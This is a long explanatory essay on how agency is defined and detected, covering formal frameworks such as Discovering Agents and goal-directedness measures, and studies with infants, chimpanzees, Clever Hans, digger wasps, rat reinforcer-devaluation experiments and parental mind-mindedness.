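*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) drops the requirement about internal states. The observer knows only how the system would respond to any sequence of inputs. She imagines an environment the system might believe it is in, and what would count as success there. The interpretation fits if no other behaviour would give the system a better chance of succeeding at least once.

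This condition doesn't rule out any system. A falling stone meets it, because we can say the stone believes that any departure from s = ½gt² would permanently end its chance of success. Given that belief, falling in any other way would be irrational. McGregor and colleagues prove that every deterministic system, meaning one that always responds in the same way to the same history, has an interpretation like this. If a system acts partly at random, we can say that its actions don't affect whether it succeeds, so every action is equally good.

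Some systems also have several interpretations that seem equally reasonable. Suppose a robot has to ring a bell at least once. It has a 90 per cent chance of ringing it in the first room, but it can't hear whether it has succeeded. If it succeeds, it goes to a room where the left button rings the bell again. If it fails, it goes to an identical-looking room where only the right button rings the bell. The robot should press the right button, because its choice matters only if it failed the first time.

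If the robot does press the right button, we can say that it is certain it failed, and so believes it is in the room where the right button works. Or we can say that it thinks it is probably in the other room, but sees no point in ringing the bell twice. McGregor and colleagues, who describe a choice with the same structure, show that both kinds of interpretation are always available, so we could not tell from the robot's behaviour which belief it has.

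In *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), which contains the proofs, McGregor and colleagues say that their results cast doubt on whether anyone can distinguish agents from non-agents in the way that Orseau and colleagues propose. The results show that finding a goal that fits isn't enough, but Orseau and colleagues also consider how much weight the goal deserves. For the falling stone, the formula is at least as short as the goal, so an observer who gives less weight to longer descriptions gains nothing by attributing the goal. But she gains a great deal by supposing that AlphaGo's network wants to win at Go.

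The main difficulty is choosing the weights. McGregor and colleagues accept that their framework can't yet say which attributions are more natural or more useful. They suspect the answer involves the limits on what real systems can remember and compute. In the meantime they study only as-if agency, meaning we can describe something as an agent for some purpose without claiming that it really is one. Any imitation would pass their test, which isn't intended to detect imitations.

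### Changing what an action does

The toy that always moves right kept doing so when the sugar moved, which showed that it wasn't seeking the sugar. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) turn this idea into a definition in *Discovering Agents*. They propose that agents are systems that would change how they choose actions if those actions influenced the world differently.

They give the example of a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. Nothing could stop the water better, so the rock's behaviour fits the goal of stopping it. But the rock would be the same size if the pipe were wider. By contrast, a firm that has found the most profitable price for its product would change that price if it learned that its customers cared more about cost.

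In another of their examples, a mouse starts in the middle of a row of three squares and can go left or right. The ground is icy, so one time in four it slips and ends up on the opposite side. The cheese is on the right nine times out of ten. If the mouse tries to go right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

and if it tries to go left, its chance is only 0.3. If we now make the ice so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way three times out of four, the two figures change places and it should try to go left. It should also go left if we leave the ice alone and usually put the cheese on the left. A mouse that adjusts to both changes, once it has had enough trials to find out about them, is an agent on this definition. (Psychologists run a similar test on rats when they make a food unpleasant and see whether the rats still work for it.)

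We can also find out what the mouse wants. Suppose we make its position irrelevant to whether it gets the cheese. If the mouse then stops adjusting to changes in the ice, it must have cared about its position only as a way of getting the cheese.

Kenton and colleagues say that a thermostat is not an agent by itself. If someone altered the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still turn it on whenever the room was cold. But if the designers had known about the alteration, they would probably have built a different thermostat. So Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They say the same about most systems that learn by trial and error and then stop learning. On this view, the Go-playing network is at most part of an agent once its training is over.

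This seems right about the rock and the toy, but the verdict on the thermostat is a little odd. The designers are agents anyway, and it isn't clear why adding a thermostat to them should make another agent. It is like saying that a radio-controlled puppet and its operator make up an agent, which is true in a way, but we learn nothing new about the puppet from it.

The observer must decide which variables to measure and must be able to change how they affect one another. She must also give the system a chance to notice the changes, or she may wrongly conclude that it isn't an agent. Kenton and colleagues prove that, if these conditions are met and five assumptions hold, their procedure correctly identifies every decision and goal. One assumption is that agents always choose the best option. Another is, roughly, that only an agent's decisions adjust to changes in how the variables affect one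 another.

This last assumption matters for detecting imitations, because Kenton and colleagues accept that their procedure can produce false positives without the full set of assumptions. A mechanical mouse that looked up in a table which way to go for each combination of ice and cheese would adjust exactly as the real mouse does. But, like Block's machine, it would need a bigger table for each new kind of change.

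### Degrees of goal-directedness

A mouse that usually goes towards the cheese seems less determined to get it than one that always does. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure this difference by how much better we can predict the mouse if we suppose that it wants the cheese than if we guess at random.

They make the predictions using models of mice that want the cheese but differ in competence. In each model, the probability of an action is proportional to e^(βu), where u is how useful the action is for reaching the goal and β is the mouse's competence. A mouse with a β of 0 chooses at random, and mice with a higher β make fewer mistakes. The measure uses whichever value of β fits best.

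Suppose that the cheese is equally likely to be on either side and the mouse goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best model also gives this a probability of 0.8. A random guess gives each direction a probability of 0.5. Using natural logarithms, the mouse's goal-directedness is

0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 − log 0.5 ≈ 0.19.

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores −log 0.5, or about 0.69, which is the highest possible score for a single choice between two options. A mouse that always goes right gets the cheese half the time and scores 0. But if the cheese were always on the right, the same mouse would score 0.69, so the observer has to make sure the situations vary.

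MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores 0 for any goal it can't affect, so by this measure a mouse can't be goal-directed towards rain. They also prove that the highest possible score increases with the number of decisions and options. For ten choices between two directions, the maximum is 6.9. A chess player might therefore score higher than a mouse because chess involves more decisions and options, not because the player is more of an agent.

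Counterintuitively, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69 for the goal of getting it. MacDermott and colleagues explain that they are measuring how unlikely it is that the mouse's success or failure is an accident. They add that anyone who dislikes this result can give a negative score to a mouse that does worse than chance.

Often we don't know the goal, so the observer has to specify a set of possible goals, and the measure uses the one that predicts best. This brings back the problem of the stone, because if the set includes the goal of moving exactly as the mouse moves, any perfectly predictable mouse will get the highest score. The result depends on the set of goals, and a careless choice of set will count many imitations as agents.

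### Frames of reference

The results of a causal experiment also depend on which variables the observer includes. If she recorded the mouse's choices and position but omitted the cheese, Kenton and colleagues' procedure would identify being in a certain square as the mouse's goal. If she recorded the position but not the choices, it would identify the position as the mouse's decision.

Even the number of agents can depend on which variables researchers include. Some learning programs contain an "actor", which picks actions, and a "critic", which predicts how much reward each action will bring. Kenton and colleagues find two agents with different goals when they include all the variables, but only one when they include fewer. They consider both descriptions accurate.

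Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that every measurement of agency is relative in this way. They begin with a version of the definition in *Defining Agency* that splits its last condition, normativity, into having a goal and adapting one's behaviour to reach it. They think that an observer can't apply any of these conditions without first making a choice:

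- She has to decide where the agent ends. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which we might treat as part of the person or as part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it.
- She has to choose a set of causal variables before she can say whether the system is the source of its own actions.
- She needs a principle for excluding trivial goals. We could say that a broken thermostat, which always sets the temperature to 20 degrees, has the goal of setting it to 20, or that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock.
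- She has to decide what counts as adapting. If a chess program always gives the same reply to the same position, we can say that it adapts to the position, or that it never changes its way of playing.

Abel and colleagues call these four choices together a reference frame, and they consider each of the choices arbitrary.

The comparison with velocity would allow people to disagree about whether a thermostat is an agent without anybody being wrong. But in physics we can convert speeds from one frame to another. If a train is moving at 30 metres per second, we add 30 to a passenger's forward speed relative to the train to get her speed relative to the track. Observers in different frames also agree about many things, such as whether two trains have collided. Abel and colleagues say that they haven't yet defined their frames mathematically or proved their claim formally. Until somebody does,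 we can't work out what an observer in one frame should conclude from a result in another.

It is also a big step from saying that several choices are possible to saying that the choice is arbitrary. Choosing a boundary looks more like choosing which thing to ask about. If I say the person is an agent, and you say the person and the stick together are an agent, we haven't contradicted each other. Abel and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that the other three conditions depend on a frame anyway.

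But some of those choices also seem better than others. An observer who forgets about the cheese has a worse account of the mouse, not just a different one. She thinks the mouse wants to be in the right-hand square, so she will be surprised when someone moves the cheese and the mouse goes left. How well we can predict the mouse's behaviour from a frame depends partly on the mouse. Abel and colleagues mention predictive power as one possible basis for choosing a frame, but they leave open which basis is best.

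### A condition on what happens inside

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, reject the idea that agency depends on a frame because they think this would make agency a property of someone's perspective rather than an objective feature of the system. That inference is hasty. A train's speed depends on the frame in which it is measured, but its speed relative to the track is objective.

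Their better argument is that relying on behaviour alone is circular. If we infer agency only from behaviour, behaving like an agent becomes our standard for being one, and we can no longer distinguish an agent from a good mimic. People who treat behaviour merely as evidence of agency can avoid this problem, but they have to say what agency is apart from behaviour.

Kagan and colleagues don't offer a full definition. They propose a condition that any agent must meet, based on how a system processes information. If I is the input at time t and R is the response, and we ignore random noise, they distinguish three classes of system:

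- Class I: R(t) = α(t) I(t). The system has no memory and only makes its input larger or smaller. The factor α can change over time, but not because of the input.
- Class II: R(t) = T[I(t)]. The system transforms its input by a fixed rule T, and its response can also depend on a memory of earlier inputs.
- Class III: R(t) = Tₜ[I(t)], where Tₜ₊₁ = G(Tₜ, R(t)). The rule itself changes as a result of the system's own responses.

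They put simple reflexes in Class I. They suggest that Class II may include what happens in some people with blindsight, who respond to things they are not aware of seeing. They argue that only Class III systems can be agents, although not all of them are.

To show that we can measure the difference, they simulated three electrical devices: a switch that they call a thermostat, a memristor (a component whose resistance depends on the voltages it has received in the past), and a memristor that also adjusted its own sensitivity. They fed each device a signal that rose and fell smoothly, and plotted the output against the input. The switch produced straight lines. The ordinary memristor traced the same loop repeatedly, because its response depended on recent inputs. The adaptive memristor traced a loop that gradually drifted.

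These are useful measurements, but the thermostat example is less convincing. The simulated switch turns on and off at fixed times rather than in response to its input. Kagan and colleagues also put on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, although engineers generally use both names for the same kind of control.

The condition excludes the Go-playing network, which has no memory and doesn't change its rule while it plays, yet Orseau and colleagues consider this network a good candidate for an agent. The adaptive memristor meets the condition, though few people would think it wants anything. An imitation can therefore meet the condition very easily. This doesn't refute Kagan and colleagues, who claim only that the condition is necessary.

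They still rely partly on behaviour, because they detect the drift by comparing inputs with outputs. Anything that produced the same drift would pass, whatever was happening inside. Looking inside the device would not settle whether its rule or its memory is changing either, because that depends on how we describe it. The adaptive memristor adjusts two of its settings according to equations that never change. It belongs in Class III if we count these settings as part of its rule, since the rule then changes, but in Class II if we count them as part of its memory, since it then follows a single fixed rule.

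## How attributions go wrong, and how experiments on animals correct them

Outside a laboratory, people almost always judge whether something is an agent at a glance rather than by measurement. A few moving shapes can be enough to convince them that they are seeing one.

Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, showed students a film, about two and a half minutes long, in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moved around a rectangle with a flap that opened like a door. The shapes were cardboard cut-outs that somebody had moved slightly between exposures. Of the 34 women who wrote down what happened, only one described it almost entirely in terms of shapes, and even she was calling the large triangle "he" by the end. The others all described living things, and nearly all of them saw people, though two saw birds. Nineteen of them told a connected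 story.

A second group of 36 women were told to treat the shapes as people, and they largely agreed about the characters. All but one called the large triangle a bully, or something similar, and half said two men were fighting over a woman. A third group of 44 watched the film backwards. All but two still described human actions, but their stories varied much more. In one, the disc had come to kill the large triangle in his prison cell.

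Heider and Simmel used words like "fight" and "chase" to describe their own film because a purely geometrical description would have been too complicated. By Dennett's standard, that suggests there is a real pattern in the film. But whoever moved the cardboard created that pattern. Even if the rectangle's door had been open, the large triangle would have kept battering the walls instead of leaving, because its movements were fixed on film.

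### A dot that takes the shortest way

Adults have spent years watching people, so they might be reading familiar human behaviour into the shapes. Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues tested babies to see whether this tendency appears earlier (*Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, 1995). Babies can't say what they saw, but they tend to look longer at things that are new or surprising.

The babies watched a small circle repeatedly jump over a rectangle to approach a large circle. Once they were looking much less, the researchers removed the rectangle, and the small circle either jumped as before or went straight across. The babies looked longer at the jump, which was now unnecessary, although novelty alone should have made them look longer at the straight path. Other babies had first seen the circle jump with the rectangle behind it, where it wasn't in the way, and they did not look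 longer at the jump later. *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy* (Csibra, 2003) reports the same pattern at nine months.

The title of the 1995 paper describes babies as taking Dennett's intentional stance, but Csibra and Gergely, who co-wrote it, made a more modest claim in *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998). They compare two explanations of why the chicken crossed the road. "To get to the other side" mentions only where the chicken ends up, while "it wanted to be on the other side" mentions its state of mind. A baby needs only the first kind of explanation to expect the straight path. She has to relate the jump to the obstacle and to the place where the circle stops, all of which she can see, but she doesn't need any idea that the circle wants or believes anything.

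The babies didn't need to see the circle start moving by itself, either. *Teleological Stance* (Wik, 2021) describes a later version in which the circle flew over the rectangle, so it might have been thrown. Nine- and twelve-month-olds still looked longer when the circle kept to the curved path after the rectangle was gone.

These experiments are usually small, so it matters whether the result holds up across studies. Wik combined 15 papers covering 1,020 babies and found that babies looked longer at the inefficient action by 0.43 of a standard deviation. They showed no reliable difference in the control conditions. But the less precise studies tended to report larger effects, which suggests that some studies finding weak or no effects were never published. Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, combined 76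 studies of 1,899 babies, including unpublished work and experiments on falling objects as well as on agents. Babies looked about two seconds longer at unexpected events than at expected ones, an effect of 0.29 of a standard deviation. The evidence of publication bias was mixed.

Kunin and colleagues also checked whether babies were merely responding to how new a scene looked. Babies looked longer at new-looking scenes, and this effect was similar in size to the effect of unexpected events, but different factors predicted the two effects. For example, showing babies the first scene until they lost interest made them respond more to a new-looking scene, but not to an unexpected event.

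The finding also held when babies were tested over video calls. In *Moderated Online Data-Collection for Developmental Research*, Chuey, Asaba and colleagues (2021) showed 27 babies a figure that had been jumping over a tall barrier and now faced a low one. The babies watched for about 20 seconds when it jumped as high as before and 14 seconds when it jumped only as high as necessary.

So babies probably do expect efficient movement, though the effect is modest and it isn't always clear what looking time measures. In *Actions Seen through Babies’ Eyes*, nine-month-olds watched a non-human figure go repeatedly to one of two objects, which then swapped places. They looked longer when the figure went to the other object, as if they had expected it to stick to its goal. But before the figure came back into view, the same babies tended to look at the old location, as if they expected it to go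 there again. Babies were also thought to prefer a character who helps another up a hill to one who gets in the way, but a large study in many laboratories, *Infants' social evaluation of helpers and hinderers* (2025), found evidence against this.

### Something that answers, something with a face

Babies about a year old will turn to look where an adult is looking. In *Whose gaze will infants follow*, Johnson, Slaughter and Carey (1998) tested whether babies would do the same for something that wasn't a person. They built an object about the size of a dog, covered it in brown fake fur, and hid a light and a beeper inside. In some conditions it had eyes, a nose and ears. In some it responded to the baby, beeping when the baby made a noise and flashing when the baby moved. In the others it beeped and flashed just as much, but in a pattern that another baby had set off, unrelated to what this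 baby did.

After a minute of this the object turned 45 degrees to one side. The researchers counted how often each baby looked the same way and subtracted the looks in the other direction. They tested 83 babies and analysed the results of 80:

| What the baby faced | Average score |
|---|---|
| A person who responded | 1.62 |
| An object with a face that responded | 1.54 |
| An object without a face that responded | 1.35 |
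| An object with a face that didn't respond | 1.18 |
| An object without a face that didn't respond | −0.46 |

The last score isn't reliably different from zero. A face or a response was enough to make babies follow the object, and having both made little difference. But moving by itself wasn't enough, since the object in the last row turned in exactly the same way as the others. Adults who saw the object responding to somebody, or with a face, said things like "it was looking around the room". Without either, most of them called it a brown thing that made a noise and turned. (When babies watch something respond to another person rather than to them, what they make of it depends more on the context, according to Beier and Carey (2013).)

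Chimpanzees also seem to need more than movement to attribute agency. In *Chimpanzees attribute agency to virtual animals, but not to self-propelled shapes*, Rapport Munro, Allritz and colleagues (2026) tested six chimpanzees at Leipzig Zoo, who moved through a virtual world by touching a screen and got real fruit when they caught a virtual pig or boar. In half the trials they couldn't win, because a competitor reached the prey first or because the prey fell over and vanished while a competitor stood next to it. The competitors were two monkeys, a cube and a pyramid. For each chimpanzee, one monkey and one shape moved, and the other two stayed still.

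The researchers recorded whether the chimpanzees banged on the competitor's image or spat, called out or made faces at it. Across 240 losing trials each, the chimpanzees did this more often to the monkeys than to the shapes (p = 0.004, a difference chance alone would rarely produce). The competitor's movement had no clear effect, but it may matter a little, since the result (p = 0.06) was close to the usual threshold of 0.05. The moving monkeys walked while the moving shapes glided, so they differed in how they moved as well as how they looked.

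### What the cues show about the thing

All these observers were looking at imitations. The triangles were cardboard, the virtual monkeys followed fixed paths, and observers blamed one monkey for a pig that fell over while the monkey stood there. The studies were designed to examine the observers, not to determine whether the triangle or the monkey was an agent.

The cues are still useful. In a forest, most things that answer when you make a noise are animals, so an answer is good evidence of an animal. It is much weaker evidence in a room where psychologists have hidden a beeper in a furry object. The strength of the evidence depends on what else nearby could produce the cue, which we can't learn by glancing at the object. Even the babies with the faceless object were only partly wrong, because experimenters hidden behind a curtain were operating it in response to them.

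Agreement among observers doesn't help much either, because if adults, babies and chimpanzees all use similar cues, the same trick may fool all of them. Attributions also vary between observers of the same thing. In *The roles of cognitive dissonance and normative reasoning in attributions of minds*, Baker, Li and colleagues (2024) asked people to write arguments for or against believing in God, then showed them a 34-second film of a robot with a woman. Those who reported feeling more inner conflict credited the robot with more of a mind.

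In the extreme case, people perceive an agent when there is nothing to observe. Wilkinson and Bell (2016), in *The Representation of Agents in Auditory Verbal Hallucinations*, point out that people who hear voices usually experience them as coming from somebody, often the same individual for years. More than 80 per cent say they can hold conversations with their voices. Some voices have no sound, and the person just experiences being spoken to. So something can seem to answer and to have its own character when no agent is present except the person it seems to address.

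### Clever Hans

In 1904 people in Berlin went to see a horse called Hans. His owner, a retired schoolteacher named Wilhelm von Osten, had spent years teaching him arithmetic. Hans answered questions by tapping a hoof, and could apparently add, do fractions, tell the date and spell out names. Von Osten didn't charge admission, and a committee of experts found no sign of a trick. Hans could also answer strangers when his owner was away, which seemed to rule out secret signals.

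The psychologist Oskar Pfungst asked Hans questions that nobody present could answer. Hans tapped the number on a card correctly 98 per cent of the time when the questioner knew it, but only 8 per cent of the time when the questioner hadn't seen the card. In another test, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered a second, so only Hans had heard both. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right, compared with 29 of 31 when the people knew the numbers.

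Hans also did badly when he couldn't see the questioner, so Pfungst began watching the people instead of the horse. After asking a question, they leaned forward very slightly to look at the hoof. When Hans reached the right number, they relaxed and their heads came up. They didn't know they were doing this, and their belief that Hans could count was helping to produce the right answers. Pfungst found that he could start Hans tapping by leaning forward without asking anything, and stop him by straightening up. He then took the horse's place, tapping with his hand while visitors thought of a number, and 23 out of 25 unknowingly showed him when to stop.

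The crowds were wrong about what Hans knew, but right that he was an agent. He got bread and carrots for correct answers, and he had noticed cues that people didn't know they were giving. Pfungst's experiments led to a better interpretation of the horse by separating two things that normally went together, the correct answer and the questioner's knowledge of it. Similarly, moving the sugar in a tube distinguishes an insect that wants sugar from a toy that always moves to the right.

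### Morgan's canon

The psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan had already warned against this kind of mistake. He had seen his fox terrier, Tony, learn to open the garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Tony used to put his head out between the railings to look at the road, and one day he happened to do it underneath the latch and the gate swung open. It took him about three weeks to start going straight to the right place. A visitor who hadn't seen him learn might have thought that he understood latches.

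In 1894 Morgan proposed that we shouldn't explain what an animal does by a higher mental ability if we can explain it by a lower one. This rule is now known as Morgan's canon. People who applied it to Hans would have looked for a simpler explanation, and they would have been right to.

Critics object that Morgan's canon guards against crediting an animal with an ability it lacks, but always at the risk of denying it one that it has. The primatologist Frans de Waal calls the second mistake "anthropodenial". It also isn't obvious which explanation is simpler. If a chimpanzee does fifty clever things, a single ability to reason might explain them more simply than fifty separate habits. And when two closely related species behave alike, it may be simpler to suppose that their minds work alike.

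Morgan later added that we may appeal to a higher ability if we have independent evidence that the animal has it. This makes the rule more reasonable, but it also means the rule applies in fewer cases. Simon Fitzpatrick (2008), in *Doing Away with Morgan's Canon*, argues that we should drop the preference for lower abilities and avoid claiming more than the evidence supports, whether the claim is for a higher or a lower ability.

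The chimpanzees who banged on the virtual monkeys may just have been frustrated at losing their fruit, and the canon would favour that explanation from the start. Rapport Munro and colleagues instead looked at the trials that the chimpanzees could win because the competitor ignored the prey. The chimpanzees still reacted to the monkeys on 24 of these occasions and to the shapes on only two, and they sometimes banged on a monkey before collecting the pig. Memories of earlier defeats might explain some of this, but the results count against plain frustration.

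### The wasp that was supposed to repeat herself

People can also be too quick to deny agency, and a famous example is the digger wasp. The wasp paralyses a cricket, drags it to the edge of her burrow, and leaves it while she goes in to look around. Then she comes out and pulls it inside. In the nineteenth century, the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away while the wasp was underground. When she came out, she dragged it back to the edge, left it, and went in again. Fabre moved the cricket forty times, and each time she did the same.

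Philosophers and cognitive scientists, including Dennett, have often used this story to show that intelligent-looking behaviour can be mindless. It seems to be the reverse of the baby's jumping dot, because the wasp looks like an agent until someone changes the situation and she fails to adjust.

Fred Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex Story*, went back to the original reports and found that retellings of the anecdote mostly left out some important details. Fabre had repeated his experiment with another colony, where the wasps took the cricket straight in after two or three interruptions. Later observers also found wasps that changed their routine.

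The simplified story generalized from the most persistent wasps to the whole species, though correcting it doesn't show that the wasp is a deep thinker. Moving the cricket was also a poor test of whether the wasp was pursuing a goal, since rechecking the burrow may be sensible when something has just moved her prey. A better test would change whether the wasp had any use for the cricket.

### Spoiling the food

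Psychologists have done something like this with rats to find out whether the rats press a lever to get food or only out of habit.

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, found a way to tell the difference. Their experiment had three stages:

1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food. A second kind arrived in the same box from time to time, whatever they did.
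2. With no lever available, the rats ate the foods and had an injection that made them ill after one of them. For some rats this was the food they had worked for, and for others it was the free food. They came to dislike whichever food had gone with the illness.
3. The rats went back to the lever, but pressing it no longer produced any food.

In the last stage, the rats that now disliked the food they had worked for pressed less than the rats that disliked the free food.

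There was no food in this last stage, so the rats never pressed the lever and got a pellet they disliked. If they had, they could have learned directly to stop, and even a pure habit would have weakened. Instead, they had learned at different times that pressing brings this food and that this food is bad, and they had to put the two together. The free food rules out a general dislike of the box as the explanation for the difference, because both groups had been ill and had come to dislike something they used to eat there.

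Suppose a rat expects a pellet from nine presses in ten and values a pellet at 10. If she calculates what a press is worth, she gets 0.9 × 10 = 9. If pellets then make her ill and their value falls to −5, the same calculation gives −4.5, so she has no reason to press. A rat with a habit has only a stored tendency to press, with a strength of, say, 9. Being ill after eating pellets doesn't change that strength, so she keeps pressing until pressing itself turns out badly.

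The same rat can go from pressing a lever for food to pressing it out of habit. In 1982 Adams rewarded some rats for 100 presses and others for 500, then made the food pellets unpleasant. The rats with 100 rewarded presses then pressed less than rats that still liked the pellets. The rats with 500 pressed about as much as rats that still liked them, although they no longer wanted to eat the pellets. Before Adams made the pellets unpleasant, an observer could not have told which rats were pressing to get them.

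Continued pressing isn't always a sign of habit, though. Bernard Balleine and Dickinson found in 1991 that rats made ill once after eating a new food kept pressing for it unless they had tasted it again in the meantime. They seem to have needed that taste to find out that they no longer liked the food. The rats that kept pressing may still have been pursuing the food as a goal, with an out-of-date idea of its value.

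Failing the test doesn't show that a creature isn't an agent, either, because the test is about why it is doing a particular thing at a particular time. In a study by David Neal, Wendy Wood and colleagues (2011), people who usually ate popcorn at the cinema ate about as much week-old popcorn as fresh popcorn, even though they said they disliked the old popcorn.

### Two criteria, and where they come from

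Cecilia Heyes and Dickinson (1990), in *The Intentionality of Animal Action*, turned this research into a general test. They say that an animal's behaviour is an intentional action only if it depends on both a desire for the outcome and a belief that the action produces it. We can check for the desire by making the outcome less attractive, and for the belief by changing what the action does.

Behaviour that looks purposeful can fail the second check. Wayne Hershberger (1986) put chicks in a runway with a food bowl that moved in the same direction as they did, at twice their speed. The bowl moved away when they walked towards it and caught up with them when they walked away. The chicks could get the food by walking away from it, but they kept chasing it. A chick running after food looks at least as much like an agent as a rat pressing a lever, but the chicks' running didn't depend on what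 it achieved.

Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff objected in 1995 that a chick might fail for other reasons. It has good reason to believe that walking towards something brings it closer, and a short time in a strange runway may not be enough to change its mind. The objection is fair, and it means that even a clear result needs some interpretation.

One way the test might be circular is if its results depended on what the experimenters already thought about rats, as Hans's answers depended on what his questioners knew. That doesn't seem to be a serious problem, because equipment can count the presses, and Adams's rats with 500 rewarded presses produced a result that a sympathetic observer wouldn't have expected.

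The choice of criteria is harder to defend, because testing more rats can't settle which criteria are right. Heyes and Dickinson took theirs from the way we ordinarily explain what people do, by what they want and believe. Someone using Barandiaran and colleagues' definition would care more about whether pressing helped to keep the rat alive, and habitual pressing usually does. Davidson, who denied that animals without language have beliefs, would not have changed his mind whatever the rats did.

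But a test can start from people's judgements and end up correcting them. People first built thermometers to measure something they knew from feeling hot and cold. Thermometers then showed that a deep cellar, which feels warm in winter and cool in summer, stays at about the same temperature all year. Similarly, we can use our explanations of one another to decide what to look for in a rat, but not to establish whether it is there. Interpretivists can accept this too, because most versions of their view require an interpretation to fit evidence like Adams's.

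Reading the results also requires interpretation. Someone could insist that the rat with 500 rewarded presses has a new goal, such as exercise, or hopes the pellets have improved. McGregor and colleagues' proofs show that some explanation of this kind will always fit. We can test each one we think of, for example by giving the rat a running wheel, but we can't test every possible one. At some point we have to judge that habit is the better explanation, and that judgement depends partly on what we think makes an explanation good.

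The test also works better on rats than on something built to pass it. A programmer could write a few lines of code that store how often an action brings a pellet and how much a pellet is worth, multiply the two, and act on the result. The program would meet both criteria. Some realists would accept it as a very simple agent, while others would say it has nothing at stake. When a rat passes, we learn something about how she chooses what to do, partly because nobody designed her to pass Adams and Dickinson's experiment.

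## Does treating something as an agent help to make it one?

The people who questioned Clever Hans believed that he could count, and their belief helped him tap the right number, but he never learned arithmetic from it. Children, however, may learn partly because of how their parents treat them. Parents treat babies as if they were asking for things, changing their minds and making jokes long before they can do these things, and most children later learn to do them all.

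### Reaching and pointing

In *Genesis of Higher Mental Functions* (1931), the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky argued that pointing begins as a failed attempt to grab something. A baby reaches for a toy that is too far away. She is trying to get the toy, not to communicate, but her mother takes the movement as a sign that she wants the toy and hands it to her. Eventually the baby connects the movement with her mother's response and starts to make it for her mother to see. The movement also gets smaller, because she no longer needs to try to grab the toy. Vygotsky concluded that the child is the last person to recognise her own gesture.

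He thought that other human abilities develop in the same way, first between people and then within the child. Children argue with one another before they can weigh reasons on their own, and adults give them orders before they can give orders to themselves. If this is right, someone who makes herself get out of bed on a cold morning is giving herself the kind of order her parents used to give her.

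The story about pointing may be too simple. *Growing Communicators* reports that by six months babies reach for things beyond their grasp especially when other people are present, and often look back and forth between the thing and the person, so their reaching may already be partly a request. One contributor to *two more on pointing* (2007), a discussion among readers of Vygotsky, thought there was already enough evidence to reject the idea that reaching turns into pointing.

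Parents' responses could still matter. Kaletsch and Liszkowski (2026) tested this in *Does Caregivers' Responsiveness Influence the Early Development of Deictic Gestures?* by changing how parents responded. They followed 82 German babies from the age of seven months and randomly chose 42 for a training group. These babies' parents watched an eight-minute video with instructions to spend at least 15 minutes a day noticing what interested their baby and responding to it promptly. The other parents got no instructions.

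When the babies were ten months old, parents in the training group responded to 79 per cent of their babies' gestures and sounds, compared with 69 per cent for the other parents. During play, 24 of the 42 babies in the training group held out or gave objects to their parents, but only 12 of the 40 others did. The training did not affect how many babies pointed (18 in one group and 16 in the other) or how many words the children could say at two.

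Many of the babies hadn't begun to point at ten months, so the researchers may have looked too early. In another study by Kaletsch and Liszkowski, training the parents of 12-month-olds did lead to more pointing a month later. The comparison group had no training of any kind, so 15 minutes of extra attention a day might have worked whatever the parents did with it. But the parents' behaviour probably helped cause the babies to start offering things.

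### Talking to babies about their minds

Hughes, Aldercotte and Foley (2016), in *Maternal Mind-Mindedness Provides a Buffer for Pre-Adolescents at Risk for Disruptive Behavior*, define the psychologists' term "mind-mindedness" as the tendency to see one's child as an agent with independent thoughts and feelings.

To measure mind-mindedness in the parents of babies, Elizabeth Meins and her colleagues film a mother playing with her baby and pick out every remark she makes about what the baby wants, thinks or feels. Somebody who knows nothing else about the family then decides whether each remark fits. In *Mind Matters*, Zeegers, Colonnesi and colleagues give the example of a baby who keeps looking at her mother's watch and touching it. The mother's remark is appropriate if she says the baby is very interested in the watch, and "non-attuned" if she says the baby is bored with it.

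Years later, the children take tests of whether they understand other people's minds. In one, a child finds a toy pig in a crisp packet and has to say what somebody who hasn't looked inside will think the packet contains.

Meins, Fernyhough and colleagues (2002), in *Maternal mind-mindedness and attachment security as predictors of theory of mind understanding*, studied 57 mothers and their babies. The mothers' appropriate remarks when the babies were six months old accounted for 11 per cent of the variation in the children's test scores at nearly four. Meins, Fernyhough and colleagues (2013), in *Mind-Mindedness and Theory of Mind*, followed 161 children from eight months to just over four years. After they allowed for social class and the mothers' general sensitivity, the correlation between such remarks and test scores was 0.22, so the remarks accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the variation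 (0.22 squared).

The link looks weaker still across many studies. Aldrich, Chen and Alfieri (2021), in *Evaluating associations between parental mind-mindedness and children's developmental capacities through meta-analysis*, combined 170 comparisons from 42 studies of various abilities and found an average correlation of 0.14, which accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation. Zeegers and colleagues found a stronger correlation of 0.30 with how securely babies were attached to their parents, which fell to 0.24 after they allowed for the parents' general sensitivity.

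These are only correlations, and genes might explain them. A mother who is good at thinking about other minds may talk more about her baby's mind and also pass on genes that make the child good at it. *Nature, Nurture, and Individual Differences in Early Understanding of Mind* reports on 119 pairs of three-year-old twins. The correlation between the twins' scores was 0.66 for identical pairs and 0.32 for fraternal pairs, who share about half as much of the genetic variation. A simple estimate of how much of the variation is due to genes is twice the difference:

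2 × (0.66 − 0.32) = 0.68.

A fuller calculation gave 67 per cent. The rest seemed to come from experiences that differed between the twins, not from the home they shared. This suggests that anything a mother does equally with both children contributes little, although she may well talk to the twins differently.

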